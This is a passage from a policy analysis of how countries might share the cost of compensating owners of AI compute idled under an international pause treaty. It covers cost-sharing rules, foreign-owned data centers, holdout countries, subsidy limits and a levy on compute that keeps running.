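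The income rule would face a serious obstacle in practice, because other countries would have to cover most of the losses of owners in the United States. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute and its share of the loss is $270 billion, the worldwide loss is about $360 billion. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so it would pay $90 billion under the income rule, and other countries would cover the remaining $180 billion of its owners' losses. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the European Union hosts less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute. Its bill would rise from at most $18 billion, if it paid only for the compute it hosts, to about $60 billion.

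Foreign governments have covered large American costs before. Allies contributed about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States beyond normal military spending. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were in immediate danger, paid the most. Governments that were equally afraid of an AI catastrophe might help compensate the owners of idled compute, but those that doubted the danger would not.

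The Gulf War payments partly followed a third rule, under which countries pay in proportion to the benefit they expect. The rule is attractive in theory because a country should be willing to pay up to the value of the protection it gets. But nobody can observe that value, and each government would save money by claiming to expect little benefit. If negotiators used population as a rough measure of lives protected, India would pay about four times as much as the United States. Using income instead would give the same result as the income rule.

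A fourth rule would charge the country where the owner is based. The United States would pay even more than if costs were shared by compute, because American companies own many data centers abroad. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If its chips are typical, Google would be owed about $90 billion for a 12-month worldwide order, and few governments would want to send much of that to one American company.

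A compromise could start with the compute rule and help only countries whose bill exceeded a set share of income. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, Country A would pay $150 billion and the other two countries would share $52.5 billion of its cost. This would still transfer money to the richest country. The treaty could instead help only poorer countries, as the Multilateral Fund does, and leave rich countries to compensate their own owners.

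### Foreign-owned data centers

Location and ownership matter most for small countries that host very large sites. If an American company had to idle a 1-gigawatt data center in Finland, it would lose $13.5 billion in profit, or about 4.5 percent of Finland's yearly output. Finland might keep the site running rather than pay that much, or it might refuse to host such a site at all.

The Multilateral Fund reduces its grants for factories that are partly foreign-owned. If a company from a developed country owns 40 percent of a factory in a developing one, the Fund generally pays only 60 percent of the eligible cost and expects the foreign owner to pay the rest. A compute treaty could divide costs the same way but assign the foreign share to the owner's home government.

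In the Finnish case, the United States would then pay. But Finland would have issued the order, so any claim under Finnish law or an investment treaty would be against Finland. The two governments would need to agree that the owner must give up such claims to accept the American payment, and that the United States will reimburse Finland if a court awards more.

Ownership is also easy to rearrange. A company could transfer its chips to a subsidiary in whichever country paid best, or sell them to an investment fund and rent them back. The treaty should define the owner as the company that ultimately controlled the chips, directly or through subsidiaries, on a date before negotiations began. A shared register could stop an owner from collecting compensation from two governments for the same chip.

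State-owned data centers need a separate rule. If a Gulf government's investment fund owned chips in Texas, American taxpayers would compensate a foreign state that may also benefit from the pause. Governments could agree to bear the losses on chips they own, wherever those chips are.

### Countries that hold out for more

Every country that stays out makes the pause less effective, and the pause raises rents, which makes staying out more profitable. Suppose a country has 1 gigawatt of compute that normally earns $15 billion a year, with $1.5 billion in avoidable costs. If the pause tripled rents, owners who kept running would make $43.5 billion a year before fixed costs. Compensating them for their normal earnings of $13.5 billion would leave them $30 billion worse off than if their country had refused to join.

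Paying the holdout $43.5 billion would encourage others to leave and demand the same. The Montreal Protocol used two better methods. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it, so early members did not risk restricting themselves alone. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which Kelly notes was among the first uses of trade sanctions in an environmental agreement.

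Trade restrictions could work unusually well for AI chips because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines needed to produce them. Member countries that controlled those companies could cut off a holdout's supply of new chips, spare parts and repairs. The holdout's existing chips would still run, but it would have fewer of them over time as some failed. The threat would be weak against a country with its own chip industry, such as China, which would have to be a party from the start.

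A treaty could also offer holdouts computing time instead of money, much as North Korea received oil. A country that idled its small cluster might get guaranteed access to permitted compute for hospitals and public services. This would cost members less than matching the profits the holdout could make while compute is scarce, and members could cut off access immediately if the country restarted its chips.

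### Rivalry over compensation

Countries that stop the same number of chips may still accuse each other of using compensation to win the next stage of the AI race. Suppose the United States pays the example data center's owner the full lost profit of $1,350 million, and a rival pays the owner of an identical one only the $350 million in cash fixed costs. The American owner ends the year with $1 billion more to spend on new chips. Across 20 gigawatts, the difference is $200 billion, or about 30 percent of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on compute in 2026.

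The treaty could set a maximum rate of compensation per chip-hour. It would also need to cover tax relief, cheap loans and unusually generous government contracts, since governments could use these instead of direct payments. The European Union polices subsidies among its own members in this way, but the German coal cases took years. The Commission also had access to detailed company accounts, which rival powers would be unlikely to share.

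A ceiling on compensation would be almost impossible to enforce for state-owned companies, because a government that owns both the chips and the bank that financed them can forgive a loan or supply new capital without calling it that. A limit on what owners may buy or switch on after the pause would be easier to check. If each country could restart only the capacity it had before the order, more generous payments would do little to increase its computing power, at least until the limit expired.

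Paying too little could also cause problems, because owners who expected less compensation in one country might move their chips to a more generous one before the order. Members could prevent this by using each chip's location on a past date to decide which country pays and at what rate.

### A levy on compute that keeps running

A levy could take the whole rise in rents on chips that keep running and use it to compensate the owners of idle chips, whereas the fee on American fishing vessels is a flat 5 percent.

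How much a levy could raise depends on how customers respond to higher prices. If a 1 percent price rise reduces the computing time they want by e percent, and the share of compute still running is q, rents are multiplied by

q^(−1/e).

The table shows what a levy would raise if it took the whole increase. Lost profit is 90 percent of normal revenue, as in the example data center.

| Share idled | Rent if e = 1 | Lost profit covered | Rent if e = 2 | Lost profit covered |
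|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times normal | 111% | 1.12 times normal | 52% |
| 50% | 2 times normal | 111% | 1.41 times normal | 46% |
| 90% | 10 times normal | 111% | 3.16 times normal | 27% |

When e = 1, customers spend the same total on fewer chips, so the levy collects all the revenue that the idle chips used to earn. That is slightly more than the owners lost, because the owners save on electricity. When e = 2, customers give up computing more readily, so at a 90 percent reduction the levy would cover about $87 billion of the $324 billion worldwide loss, and governments would have to pay the rest.

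Nobody knows which case is closer to what would happen after so large a cut. Some businesses now depend on AI and might pay ten times as much for a while, but others would switch to smaller models or to human workers. A ban on frontier training would also remove some of the customers most willing to pay. It might therefore be safer to treat the levy as a contribution to the cost than to promise owners that it will cover everything.

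The levy would raise much less if only one country idled its chips, because customers could rent from data centers abroad and rents at home would hardly rise. It would work best under a treaty that covered most of the world's compute. Its members should pool the proceeds, because otherwise a country that received most of the operating permits would collect most of the money, and one that idled all its chips would have nothing to tax.

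Taxing each owner's actual receipts would protect cloud companies with old fixed-price contracts, but a company that sells computing time to its own AI division could report an artificially low price. Companies with fixed-price customers would struggle to afford auctioned permits, although they could take their contracts into account when bidding. Hospitals and other exempt users might need a rebate.

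High rents would also make cheating more profitable. At $2.74 an hour and 70 percent use, an H100 earns about $17,000 a year. If rents rose to 3.16 times normal, an owner who hid a chip and paid no levy could earn $53,000 a year from it, recovering a $30,000 purchase price in about seven months. Part of the levy should therefore fund inspections before any of it goes to the owners of idle chips.
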